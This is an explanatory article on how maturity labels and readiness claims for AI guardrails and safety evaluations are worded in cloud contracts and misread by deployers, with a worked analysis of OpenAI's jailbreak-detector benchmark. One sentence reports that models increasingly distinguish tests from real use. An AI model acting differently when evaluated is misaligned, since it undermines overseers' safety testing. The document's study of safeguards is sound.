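# How maturity labels and readiness claims for AI safeguards are communicated and misread

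## What are AI safeguards, maturity labels and readiness claims?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a test that a model must pass before release. Many safeguards are released as software products, and their suppliers give them maturity labels, which are the software industry's terms for a product's stage of development, such as "experimental", "preview", "beta" or "generally available". Suppliers also make readiness claims, which are statements that a safeguard is fit for real use, such as "production ready" or "99% accurate". A business that builds on an AI model has to decide, partly from such wording, how much to rely on a safeguard, and it can err by trusting a weak one or leaving out a good one.

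UiPath (2026), which sells software for automating office work, announced in May that three new guardrails were available in "public preview". Suppose a developer at a bank uses UiPath's tools to build a customer chatbot and turns on the filter for hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that builds a product on what others supply. UiPath is a provider, an organisation that supplies a model, guardrail or evaluation. Microsoft is also a provider here, because the filter runs on its Azure AI Content Safety service. Microsoft's documentation for that service has "(preview)" beside custom categories of harmful content but not beside the standard harm categories. So the "preview" label on UiPath's filter probably describes UiPath's new connection to the service rather than the classifier that detects harmful content, but the developer could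 not tell that from the label.

A guardrail is a component that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks, changes or flags it. Guardrails can be built in very different ways. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, sorts content filters into language models that act as safeguards, programmable guardrails, and classifiers that are not language models. A provider can give any of these the same label.

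A safety evaluation tests how often a model or guardrail behaves unsafely. It counts as a safeguard when a developer uses the result to justify a release. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also reports that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. An evaluation can therefore be immature too, and a deployer has much the same trouble interpreting "passed our safety tests" as interpreting "preview".

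### Where "alpha" and "beta" come from

The *beta* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, traces the terms "alpha" and "beta" to checkpoints at IBM in the early 1960s. An alpha test covered single units or modules of a program, and a beta test was the first test of the whole system. The names came from earlier A- and B-tests for hardware.

*SPACE/1401 Product Test* (Branscomb, 2011) is a first-hand account of IBM's hardware tests by Chuck Branscomb, who worked on the company's 1401 computer. A separate department held formal approval rights over announcement (the A-test), entry into production (the B-test) and shipment to customers (the C-test). It reported to the division president, not to the laboratory that had designed the machine. A president who wanted to announce a product without the department's approval had to take the matter to IBM's Corporate Management Committee.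 The testers also checked brochures and other marketing material against what the machine could do.

The glossary describes the A-test as a feasibility study done before any commitment to design, while Branscomb remembers submitting a complete working system. Branscomb was recalling one machine half a century later, and practice may have varied. In both accounts, though, the letter referred to a particular test, and in Branscomb's the testers were independent of the builders.

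That link weakened once companies offered betas to the public. Chen, a Microsoft programmer, recalls in the column *Windows Confidential* that alpha versions used to stay in the building and beta versions went to a few trusted testers who wrote detailed reports. When Microsoft later offered a public beta of its antivirus program, Security Essentials, people took all 75,000 places within a day. Chen suspected that most of them wanted an early copy more than they wanted to test it. Because of long-running betas, users had come to expect beta software to work fully or almost fully. In response, Microsoft's Windows teams released software as "beta" only when they could no longer change its architecture much.

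Gmail, the best-known case, carried the beta label for five years. When Google removed it, *Gmail leaves beta, launches "Back to Beta" Labs feature* (Coleman, 2009) noted the view that the meaning of "beta" had become debatable. Users who missed the grey "BETA" under the logo could switch it back on. *Gmail drops 'beta' label to woo business customers* (Vanacore, 2009) reported Google's concession that the change had more to do with winning business customers than with any milestone in development. A Google manager quoted in TechRadar's *Google Mail finally emerges from beta* (2009) said that some chief information officers had refused to consider anything labelled "beta", and admitted that the company had never had a consistent definition of the word. Yet for two years the business package those officers were turning down, though still in beta, had come with round-the-clock support and a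 service level agreement (SLA), a contractual promise about uptime or response, with compensation if the provider breaks it.

### What a provider may be vouching for

A label on a guardrail might mean that the provider will give warning before changing the interface, which is the set of commands the deployer's software uses to call the guardrail. It might mean that the provider will support the service by keeping it running and responding when it breaks. Or it might mean that a deployer can expect the guardrail to stop the harm it is meant to stop.

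Software engineers have mostly used maturity labels such as "preview" to describe interfaces and support. *Experimental Preview*, an entry in the Microservice API Patterns catalogue of software interface designs, defines a preview as access on a best-effort basis, with no commitment about functionality, stability or how long the product will last. The catalogue ranks this as the weakest support commitment a provider can give. The reasons it lists for offering a preview are that the provider stays free to change the design and that customers can start building early and send comments. A provider could follow this pattern whether its guardrail works very well or hardly at all. Contracts add details that vary between providers.

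An invented example shows how the three differ. A provider moves a filter for malicious prompts from preview to general availability (GA), the stage at which it offers a product to all customers with its normal support and terms. It promises not to change the interface for two years and signs a service-level agreement (SLA) for 99.9% uptime. In the first month, attackers send 1,000 malicious prompts to a bank's chatbot that uses the filter. The filter responds to all of them on time and in the documented format, but it classes 450 as harmless and lets them through. The provider has still kept all its promises and owes no compensation. The bank may not find out for some time, because in its logs a missed attack looks the same as an ordinary question that the filter correctly passed.

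This filter lacks protective performance, which means how much of the harm it targets a safeguard stops and how many false alarms it raises. Measuring this requires running the filter on prompts known to be attacks and on prompts known to be harmless. A provider can take a product through every release stage without running either test.

### Stages, claims and scales with criteria

A provider decides what stage its product is at, so it makes a maturity label such as "preview" true by declaring it, and no test of the filter could refute the label. A readiness claim such as "99% accurate" describes how the filter behaves. A test can show it to be false, provided the claimant has named the test data and explained what counted as accurate. "Production ready" has features of both, because it sounds like a finding about fitness but a company may apply it to whatever it has decided to sell.

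Engineers in other fields have tried to tie a technology's stage to evidence. NASA introduced technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1980s, first with seven levels and later with nine, according to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* gives each level a definition and exit criteria, which are the evidence a team must produce to pass. At level 1, where researchers have only observed basic principles, the evidence is a peer-reviewed publication. At level 5, it includes documented tests whose results agree with the team's predictions, and at level 9, it includes documented results from an actual mission.

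Even on this scale, a readiness assessment covers only one component of risk, the maturity of the technology. The US Government Accountability Office's *TRA Guide*, written for people who carry out these assessments, cautions that they do not assign a risk level to a project or judge whether the system will meet its performance goals.

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the scale to machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, because they thought NASA's own process was overkill for most such work. Their levels start at 0, and a project moves up only after a review. The reviewers are the head of the laboratory alone at level 0, fellow researchers at level 1, and engineers from applied teams at level 3. At level 4, the developers must use real, representative data and report measures that matter to the eventual user, such as the number of false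 positives. A short document called the TRL Card accompanies the project and records its methods and status. A system with several parts takes the level of its lowest part, so the bank's chatbot, with a finished model and a preview guardrail, would take the guardrail's level.

A high maturity level can still mislead. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) review a growing literature in which researchers argue that NASA's scale suits AI poorly, because AI systems depend on their data, behave partly at random and may degrade when conditions change after deployment. Vasquez and colleagues also cite case studies by Browne and colleagues in which commercially mature systems, at TRL 9, scored as low as level 1 once assessors set minimum thresholds for areas such as governance and data.

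The nine-level scale that Vasquez and colleagues propose gives a rough idea of what "beta" could mean if it were backed by evidence, though a provider can use the label without meeting any of the scale's conditions. A beta programme belongs at level 7, because the system is running in its real environment. Level 9 requires monitoring for declining performance, so a product launched without such monitoring stays below that level. Assessors also grade a broad claim on evidence for the whole claim, so a filter tested only on English prompts but sold for all languages would lose marks.

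### Overreliance and underuse

Overreliance means relying on a safeguard more than its protection justifies, for example by dropping other checks. Underuse means leaving out a safeguard that would have helped, for example because its label discouraged the deployer. Identifying either problem requires knowing both what the deployer does and how well the safeguard works.

The distinction comes from research on automation, where *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley) called the two failures misuse and disuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates them with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance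 to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also defines overreliance by what people do, not what they feel. At the bank, a manager who doubts the filter but cancels human review to save money may therefore be overrelying on it, while one who trusts it completely but keeps the review is not.

Lee and See also say trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Maturity labels seem likely to have this effect because providers use only a handful of them for all their products. A filter that catches 50% of attacks and one that catches 95% may both be labelled "generally available".

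Most of this research concerns people who watch a machine at work or judge its outputs one at a time. A deployer makes the main decision earlier, when designing the system, and the guardrail then runs on all the traffic without anyone reviewing each case. A deployer who over-relies on the guardrail may leave out a second filter or a human check on unusual conversations, or give a chatbot permission to move money.

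### From label to harm

Therkelsen and Fiebich (2001), in *Message to desired action*, argue that a communication succeeds only if it completes six steps: people must receive it, pay attention to it, understand it, believe it, remember it and act on it. Lee and See use a similar chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Five steps are enough for a label on a guardrail.

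1. The deployer notices the label. A developer who turns a filter on from a settings page may never have read the release notes.
2. The deployer understands it in some way, rightly or wrongly. The developer may take "generally available" to mean "effective".
3. The deployer believes it. People used to endless betas may regard "beta" as a formality, and people used to advertising may discount "production ready".
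4. The deployer acts on it, by cancelling the human review, say, or by leaving the filter out.
5. The action does harm. For a cancelled review, that means an attack arrives, the guardrail misses it, and nothing else stops it.

A reassuring label leads to harm only if every step in the chain occurs. If half of all deployers noticed the label, and each later step followed from the one before in half of all cases, the label would lead to harm about 3% of the time. A cautionary label can lead to harm when one of the first three steps fails, because a deployer who overlooks, misreads or ignores "experimental" may rely on an unfinished filter. Some deployers also drop other checks because of cost or a deadline, not because of the label.

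Few studies observe deployers of guardrails at any of these steps. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports interviews with five practitioners who were building products on language models, including banking chatbots. The interviews covered how teams find, diagnose and fix failures, not how they read labels. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff in security operations centres, comes somewhat closer. Nearly all the participants named having the model draw on retrieved documents as a protection against invented answers and overreliance, but only one reported using it. Practitioners' recommendations are evidently a poor guide to what they install, and the study calls for field research on which safeguards work in practice.

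The closest evidence on how labels change decisions therefore concerns programmers who choose unfinished components, buyers of security products, doctors and patients who read a drug's official status, and drivers of partly automated cars. These groups differ from the bank's developer in how much they can check for themselves and how soon they find out they were wrong.

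## What do "preview", "beta" and "generally available" commit a provider to?

In the contracts of large cloud companies, "preview" and "beta" mostly mean that the provider is withholding promises. A customer who uses a preview normally has no service-level agreement, a weak claim to support and a low cap on compensation. The provider makes some of these promises once the product is generally available. The preview terms of Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) do not promise how many attacks a guardrail will stop, and general availability does little to change that.

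Google and AWS each apply one basic set of conditions to every early stage. Google Cloud groups anything it marks "Early Access", "Alpha", "Beta", "Preview" or "Experimental" as "Pre-GA Offerings", and AWS (2026) uses "Beta Service" in much the same way. A deployer on either platform therefore starts with the same rights whether a filter is "experimental" or in "beta", even though "experimental" sounds riskier. Microsoft's preview terms, last updated in November 2026, do distinguish between previews and leave other matters to the customer's main contract. Under one such contract, the Microsoft Cloud Agreement, Microsoft supplies previews "as-is" and "with all faults".

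| Conditions for previews and betas | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production use | Test environments only, unless Google states otherwise | No general ban; generative AI previews "not intended" for production; outright ban for early access previews | Evaluation only, unless AWS states otherwise |
| SLA | None | None under the Microsoft Cloud Agreement | None |
| Technical support | None, unless Google states otherwise | Varies by product | No commitment in the beta terms |
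| Sensitive data | Customers should not process personal or regulated data, unless Google states otherwise | No personal data in early access previews; customers may process it in AI containers they run themselves | Customers should not process sensitive data, unless AWS states otherwise |
| Liability | At most $25,000, or the contract's general limit if that is lower | No limited warranties under the Microsoft Cloud Agreement | At most what the customer paid for the beta in the previous 12 months |
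| Protective performance | No promise | No promise; a warning that preview models may be easier to jailbreak | No promise |

Microsoft's support for previews has varied by product. For Azure Active Directory, its service for managing logins, Microsoft (2022) offered help from support staff during public previews but no formal support during private previews, which were open only to invited customers.

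The condition on sensitive data limits where customers can use preview guardrails. A prompt filter has to read whatever people type, and a bank's customers type names and account numbers. A bank that follows Google's advice to keep personal data out of previews therefore cannot use a preview filter with real customers, even where Google permits production use. It can test the filter only on invented or anonymised conversations, which may be easier or harder to classify than real ones. Microsoft makes an exception for AI services in containers, which are software packages that customers run on machines they control, and lets the customer decide whether a preview is suitable for regulated data.

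The provider's freedom to withdraw a preview also matters more when the product is a safeguard. Google may change, suspend or discontinue a pre-GA product without notice, and AWS may cut off access to a beta at any time. If a preview translation feature disappears, somebody soon complains, but the effect of losing a preview filter depends on how the deployer wrote the chatbot. A chatbot that waits for the filter's result will stop answering, while one that continues without it will let every message through unchecked. AWS also ends access to a beta automatically when it releases the GA version and doesn't undertake to carry over the customer's content, so a bank might have to rebuild its settings at that point.

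If a bank paid $500 a month for a beta filter on AWS and, after a year, lost $2 million to an attack that the filter missed, AWS would owe it at most $6,000, or nothing if the beta had been free. Under Google's preview terms, liability would be capped at $25,000 or less. A large bank may have negotiated better terms, and the law sometimes overrides such limits. Google's cap, for instance, does not apply to liability for fraud, or for death or injury caused by negligence.

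### Microsoft's different kinds of preview

Microsoft describes ordinary Azure previews as "for optional evaluation". It sets much stricter terms for its Early Access Previews, which include anything designated "frontier", "early access", "private preview", "research" or "experimental". Unless a product's documentation states otherwise, customers may use these only to test them internally and send feedback. They may not run them in a live system, process personal data with them, or share them with anyone outside. Customers' use of the preview is also confidential.

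Microsoft sets separate conditions for generative AI previews. It says it does not intend them for production or a live operating environment, which is weaker than the "may not" in the early access terms. So a developer who sees "preview" on an Azure feature still has to find out whether it is an ordinary preview, an early access preview or a generative AI preview. That can be hard to tell for a guardrail, since not every content filter is a generative model.

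The same document links a maturity label to safety, which is rare. Microsoft warns that preview models in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, may carry higher risks of harmful output and "greater susceptibility to jailbreaking", meaning that users may find it easier to bypass their safety rules. It tells customers to read each model's documentation and add suitable protections, including its own Content Safety filters. The warning is useful, but deployers can't do much with it beyond being careful. Microsoft doesn't quantify the risk, and the warning is about models, so it doesn't show how a preview filter compares with a finished one.

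A deployer who follows the advice may come to depend on more preview features, because the preview section of the terms also covers custom categories in Content Safety, the AI-assisted safety evaluations, and an AI Red Teaming Agent that simulates attacks on an application. A team could easily end up using a preview test to check a preview filter on a preview model. Sending harmful material through these evaluation features does not by itself break Microsoft's acceptable use policy, as long as the application under test was not built to produce harmful content.

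### What general availability adds

The clearest benefit of GA is stability. Under its customer agreement, AWS (2026) must give at least 12 months' notice before discontinuing a material function of a GA service the customer is using, with exceptions such as emergencies or legal requirements. It must give 90 days' notice before making an SLA worse. Google Cloud describes GA products as open to all customers, "ready for production use" and covered by an SLA where one applies.

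Compensation changes much less when a service becomes generally available. AWS supplies its GA services "as is" too, disclaims any warranty that they are fit for a particular purpose, and again limits its liability to 12 months of fees for the service concerned. The bank that lost $2 million could still have recovered at most $6,000 if the filter had been generally available. Customers in the European Union have somewhat more protection, because the customer agreement's disclaimers and caps do not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct by AWS.

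Several of the legal protections that come with general availability (GA) concern intellectual property. Google offers no indemnity for pre-GA products, so it does not promise to defend customers against third-party claims. Microsoft excludes early access previews from its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers who are sued over a model's output. For products the commitment does cover, the customer must not have disabled or evaded the content filters or other safety systems. This gives customers a legal reason to keep the filters on, regardless of how well they work.

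Microsoft also says explicitly that customers should not rely on a released service for anyone's safety. Its product terms define "High-Risk Use" as any use in which an error or failure of an online service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. Customers take that risk themselves. They must design their applications to stay reasonably safe even when the service fails, and they must cover Microsoft's costs if somebody sues, including over claims that Microsoft was negligent. A deployer who drops a second check because a filter has become generally available is therefore doing roughly the opposite of what the contract requires, at least in high-risk uses.

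Google does make one promise about how a product will perform, but only for Premium Software, its name for a category of programs that customers run on systems they manage. Google Cloud warrants that this software will materially match its documentation for one year, and it will repair, replace or refund software that doesn't. If a guardrail were sold on those terms, the warranty would cover only what its documentation states. If the documentation gave a detection rate on a named set of attacks, the customer could test the product against that rate and complain if it fell short. But if the documentation said only that the product "detects malicious prompts", a filter that missed nearly half of them might still conform.

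### Products with no label

Providers rarely mark a product "GA". They usually put "(preview)" beside unfinished features and nothing beside the rest, so developers have to infer that an unlabelled feature is generally available.

A feature with no maturity label could still fall under the preview terms of Google Cloud or AWS. Google Cloud counts a product as pre-GA if it carries an early-stage label or if Google has not yet added it to its official list of services. AWS's preview terms cover everything that is "not yet generally available", and mention the labels "beta", "preview", "pre-release" and "experimental" only as examples. A deployer who wants to be sure has to check Google's list or ask the provider.

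### Who may publish what they find

Providers promise nothing about protective performance, so deployers depend on test results, and the providers' terms also affect who may publish them. A general clause in the AWS service terms lets any customer benchmark AWS services. The customer may publish the results, or let someone else run the tests and publish them, if the publication includes everything needed to repeat the test and the customer allows AWS to benchmark the customer's own products and publish those results.

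The terms for betas are very different. AWS owns all "Test Observations", which it defines as information about a customer's use or testing of a beta, including observations about its performance. AWS may use them as it likes, but the customer may use them only for its own internal evaluation. They are confidential, as is any other information about a beta, "including the existence of" it. Under the AWS customer agreement, the duty of confidentiality lasts for the length of the contract and five years afterward. AWS's terms of August 2025 already contained the same beta and benchmark clauses (AWS, 2025).

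AWS does not explain how the two clauses interact, but the beta terms are more specific, so a cautious lawyer would follow them. Suppose the bank sends 1,000 attacks to a beta filter and 450 get through. It may use that result to decide whether to adopt the filter, but it may not publish the figure or warn another bank. Once the filter is generally available, the bank can repeat the test and publish the new result. By then the bank has lost access to the beta, so nobody outside AWS can show whether the filter improved between the two stages.

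AWS's confidentiality clause probably does not make a publicly announced beta secret, since such terms usually exempt public information. That exemption would not cover a customer's own error rates, because they would be new information. Even if AWS has never enforced the clause against anyone who tested a guardrail, the clause could still reduce what the public learns, because a customer's lawyers can refuse permission to publish without AWS contacting them.

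Providers have a reasonable case for some secrecy during a beta. The product changes quickly, so a published failure may be out of date within weeks, and a list of working attacks helps attackers. Such a list would be just as useful to them after release, but AWS then requires anyone who publishes a benchmark to include enough detail for others to repeat it. For a safeguard test, that could mean publishing the successful attacks.

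Google has loosened its restrictions on benchmarking but still keeps some. Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* (2021) required customers to get Google's written consent before publishing results. Google Cloud has since dropped that requirement, and its change log lists edits to the benchmarking clause in 2022 and 2023 and a clarification in December 2025. Customers may now publish results if they give enough detail to repeat the test and let Google test their products in return, but they must run the test themselves and not through a third party. A bank could therefore hire an independent laboratory to test a released filter on AWS, but not on Google Cloud.

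It is less clear whether Google's permission covers previews. The permission applies to "Services", and Google states that pre-GA products are not Services, although it applies many of the same terms to them. Microsoft requires customers to keep early access previews confidential, but its supplemental terms contain no similar general rule for ordinary previews. Of the three companies, AWS places the tightest restrictions on what customers may reveal about a product that anyone can sign up to try.

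### How Google changed its labels

Google's history shows that a release label can be only loosely connected to the conditions attached to it. Until October 2014, Google used "trusted tester", "limited preview" and "preview" for cloud products it had not fully released. That month, Google Cloud (2014) called these names confusing and specific to Google, and replaced them with "alpha" and "beta", which it considered closer to standard practice in software.

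At the time, Google described beta products as feature-complete and suitable for "limited production use cases", though without a service-level agreement or full support. It discouraged customers from relying on them fully until general availability. A bank could have taken this as permission to try a beta filter on a small part of its traffic.

Six years later, Google brought back the name "preview". Google Cloud's *And then there were two* (2020) reduced four stages (early access, alpha, beta and GA) to two, "Preview" and "General Availability". Google gave simplicity as the reason and did not mention that it had once dropped "preview" for being confusing. The announcement described previews as ready for customers "to test and evaluate" and GA products as ready for production. It also said that a product's stage signals its "production-worthiness", support, polish and price.

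Google Cloud also dropped the allowance for limited production use from its general definition of a preview, and now intends previews for test environments only, unless it states otherwise. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) went further, contractually barring customers from using these previews for commercial or production purposes, or disclosing their output to third parties, unless Google gave written permission.

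In a later version of the same document, Google Cloud exempts some previews from the two restrictions when customers use them through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The exemptions cover major models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as paid generative AI previews. A customer may therefore be allowed to build a commercial product on one Google preview but breach the contract by doing the same with another. Where the ban on disclosing output still applies, someone who tested a preview might be able to publish a failure rate but could not show readers the harmful answers behind it.

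### The same words at other companies

Outside the large cloud providers, "beta" and "preview" can describe products that their makers call ready for production. Comet, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, has described the guardrails in its Opik product as both "beta" and production-ready. The chip designer Qualcomm has described its developer previews as "typically ready for production use". Google, by contrast, uses "preview" by default for products that belong in a test environment.

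Each of these companies is free to define its terms, and a customer who reads the definitions will not be misled. But a developer who assumes that "preview" means the same thing at every supplier can make mistakes. Somebody used to Qualcomm's previews could put a Google preview into production and break Google's terms, while somebody used to Google's might underuse another company's guardrail by leaving it out when its maker considers it finished.

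### The stages of some real guardrails

Providers assign stages to individual features, so one guardrail product can contain features at several stages. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for applications built on its Bedrock AI platform, became generally available in April 2024. In December 2024, AWS added a preview of automated reasoning checks, which use formal logic to compare a model's answer with rules the deployer supplies, such as a bank's conditions for a loan. The checks became generally available in August 2025, about eight months later. For comparison, Google Cloud says its own previews last six months on average.

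During those eight months, a deployer who asked whether Bedrock Guardrails was finished would have needed separate answers for different parts of it. The same applies to newer additions, such as the stateful guardrails that Amazon introduced in November 2026, which keep information from one request to the next. Customers have used the older filters for far longer.

Microsoft built up its groundedness detection in a similar way. The feature, announced in March 2024, looks for statements in a model's answer that the source documents do not support. In September 2024, Microsoft added a preview of a correction feature that rewrites those statements. Detection and correction can fail in different ways. For example, the detector may miss an invented interest rate, or the corrector may replace it with another wrong one. A deployer therefore needs separate evidence for each feature, and a single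 stage name for the whole product would hide the difference between them.

### Labels in the supply chain

Many deployers never deal directly with the company that runs their guardrail. A bank that uses UiPath's "public preview" filter has a contract with UiPath, which has one with Microsoft, which runs the classifier. Each label affects only the terms of its own contract. The finished state of the underlying classifier doesn't entitle the bank to an SLA from Microsoft, and UiPath can call its version a preview indefinitely.

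UiPath's label probably understates the filter's maturity, but a reseller could build an unfinished filter into a product it describes as generally available, and its customers would see no label on the filter. Google Cloud addressed a version of this problem in its own products in May 2026, when it clarified that using a pre-GA component inside a GA service does not cancel its "unrelated" commitments for that service. The uptime promise to the bank would still cover a chatbot platform that contained a preview filter, but the bank should not expect it to cover the filter.

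The original provider's terms can also make it hard for a reseller to be open. Microsoft does not allow customers to provide early access previews to third parties, so a reseller should not build on them. A reseller that used an AWS beta would have to keep its test results to itself, because AWS restricts those results to internal evaluation. If AWS had not announced the beta publicly, the reseller could not even tell the bank that the component existed.

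Support depends on who has a contract with whom. AWS does not support its customers' own users unless it has a separate agreement to do so. When a company buys Google's services through a reseller, Google Cloud pays any SLA credits through that reseller and provides support only if someone has ordered it from Google. If a bank buys a filter through a reseller and the filter starts missing attacks, the bank has to report the problem to the reseller. The reseller may have no access to the classifier behind the filter and, if that component is still a preview, may have no right to support from the company that runs it.

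## Does the label say how well the safeguard works?

A provider might wait until a guardrail works well before dropping the "preview" label, even if it promises nothing about how well the guardrail protects. If providers did this consistently, deployers could learn something from the label that isn't in the contract. OpenAI's Guardrails library is a free package of safety checks that developers add to applications built on language models. It is a useful case because OpenAI describes it in conflicting ways and has published test results for it.

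OpenAI calls the library "Preview" on its Python download page, but the documentation's home page, *Guardrails*, lists "Production ready for real-world LLM applications" among the reasons to use it. The library's version number is 0.2.1, and programmers usually take a number below 1.0 to mean that the interface may still change. Cankurt's *OpenAI Guardrails* dates that version to December 2025 and still gave it as the latest release in April 2026. The JavaScript edition has the same version number and "Preview" title, according to Pkg Stats' *@openai/guardrails*.

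OpenAI could defend both descriptions, since code can run reliably in a live application while its interface is still changing. But a developer who starts from the download page will think the product is unfinished, and one who starts from the documentation will think it is finished. Both descriptions cover eight checks, from a web address filter to a jailbreak detector, and a developer can't infer from either how many attacks the detector catches.

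### OpenAI's jailbreak benchmark

The jailbreak detector uses a language model to check whether the user is trying to manipulate the application into breaking its rules in the recent conversation. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Jailbreak Detection*, the model returns a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector acts if the score reaches a threshold that the developer sets, which is 0.7 in OpenAI's sample configuration. The developer also chooses the model, and the default is gpt-4.1-mini.

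OpenAI tested four models on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. It sampled the attacks from a pool of three public collections. One of these, the Red Queen corpus, made up three quarters of the pool. For the harmless half, OpenAI took single prompts that a public dataset listed as neither adversarial nor harmful and used gpt-4.1 to expand each one into a five-turn dialogue.

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are attacks. Lowering the threshold usually raises both recall and the false positive rate, so one number can't describe a detector's performance. OpenAI therefore reports each model's precision at several levels of recall, and its recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

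| Model | Precision at 0.90 recall | Precision at 0.95 recall | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 3.0 seconds |
| gpt-5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 7.4 seconds |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.968 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1.5 seconds |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.000 | 7.1 seconds |

The default model's recall is 0.000 when false alarms must stay under 1% of harmless conversations, but it can reach about 0.90 if the developer accepts more false alarms. OpenAI doesn't explain the zero, but it probably occurs because the model gives many conversations the same high confidence score. Most of those conversations are attacks, but they probably also include more than 1% of all harmless conversations. No threshold can separate conversations with the same score, so the developer can keep false alarms under 1% only by flagging nothing.

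Half of the conversations in the sample are attacks, so a detector that flagged every conversation would have a precision of 0.500. The default model's precision is also 0.500 when it catches 95% of the attacks. It apparently has to flag nearly all conversations to catch that many, which makes it useless as a detector.

Developers get this model by default. OpenAI may have chosen it because it was the fastest of the four, and customers notice when a chatbot pauses before each answer.

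### When attacks are rare

Precision on a half-and-half sample is a poor guide to precision in use, because most chatbots receive far more harmless messages than attacks. The base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful, makes a large difference. To see how large, a deployer first has to work out the false positive rate from OpenAI's figures. When a sample contains equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations,

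precision = recall ÷ (recall + false positive rate)

and therefore

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

For the default model at a recall of 0.90, this gives 0.90 × 0.032 ÷ 0.968, or about 3%.

Suppose a bank's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 100 of them are attacks. The detector catches 90 of the attacks but also flags about 3% of the 99,900 harmless conversations, or about 3,000. Only about 3% of its flags are correct, compared with 97% on the benchmark, even though its detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

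Whether that is acceptable depends on what the bank does with a flag. The library normally halts the request, so the bank would block about 33 innocent customers for every attacker. If its staff reviewed the flagged conversations instead, they would read about 34 to find each attack. That could be worthwhile, because the detector has narrowed 100,000 conversations to about 3,060 and kept 90 of the 100 attacks. But a bank that misunderstood a correct figure and expected 97% of flags to be right might underuse the detector, concluding that it was broken and switching it off.

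With gpt-4.1, the best model in the benchmark, the false positive rate at the same recall is about 0.09%. The bank would get about 90 false alarms a month along with its 90 catches, so about half of the flags would be right. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only about two errors in the benchmark's 2,000 harmless conversations. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 360 false alarms a month.

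The default model would still produce many more false alarms than gpt-4.1, and OpenAI's descriptions of the library are the same for both.

The share of attacks in the test sample also affected precision in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a comparison published by Mozilla.ai. The testers hid malicious instructions in emails and in tables, and checked whether open-source detectors would find them. One detector, Deepset, caught nearly all the attacks in both formats, with a precision of 0.64 on emails and 0.78 on tables. Its precision was higher on tables only because that test contained twice as many attacks. Both tests used the same 11,248 harmless prompts, and the precision figures imply that Deepset wrongly flagged about 6,300 of them each time.

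### From the benchmark to a live chatbot

The bank's false positive rate could also differ from the benchmark's. OpenAI built its harmless conversations from clearly innocent prompts, while real customers ask how card fraud works or paste in a scam email to check whether it is genuine. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since the JavaScript edition of *Jailbreak Detection* advises developers to raise the threshold to 0.8 or 0.9 if the detector flags too many "benign-but-edgy prompts". The benchmark contains few such prompts, if any, so the bank can't use it to estimate how often they would set off the detector.

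The synthetic conversations may also have favoured some models. OpenAI used gpt-4.1 to write the harmless dialogues, and gpt-4.1 then got the best score at telling them apart from attacks. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran into a similar problem in *BELLS-O*, an independent benchmark of guardrails. They used a Mistral model to write some of their harmful prompts, and a small Mistral model then came first by a wide margin, detecting about 97% of all harmful prompts. After they had a different model reword the synthetic prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. OpenAI's results suggest that any such advantage is limited, since gpt-5 did nearly as well as gpt-4.1, and gpt-4.1-mini, from the same family, did much worse.

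OpenAI does not report recall or the false positive rate at the 0.7 threshold in its sample configuration. A developer who copies that configuration therefore doesn't know how much it will catch or how many false alarms it will raise, and many probably never check. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) describes people who did the same with decision models, a new type of fast classifier, keeping the default threshold of 0.50 without testing whether it suited their task.

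The library includes a tool for running this test. Developers can supply their own conversations, mark which ones the detector should flag, and compare several models. The bank would learn more from a few thousand of its own harmless conversations than from OpenAI's benchmark, in which the provider is also testing its own product.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released another safeguard, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 as a "research preview". Its two language models, 120b and the smaller 20b, read a written policy and judge whether content breaks it, so a company can change its rules by editing the policy instead of training a new classifier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* described the preview as a way to gather feedback.

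OpenAI published accuracy figures at the same time, in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In its internal test, the larger model was accurate 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy, so accuracy on a single policy could be much higher. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, but a model that was right 85% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 44% of the time if its errors were independent. On the same test, the much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and an internal OpenAI model called Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

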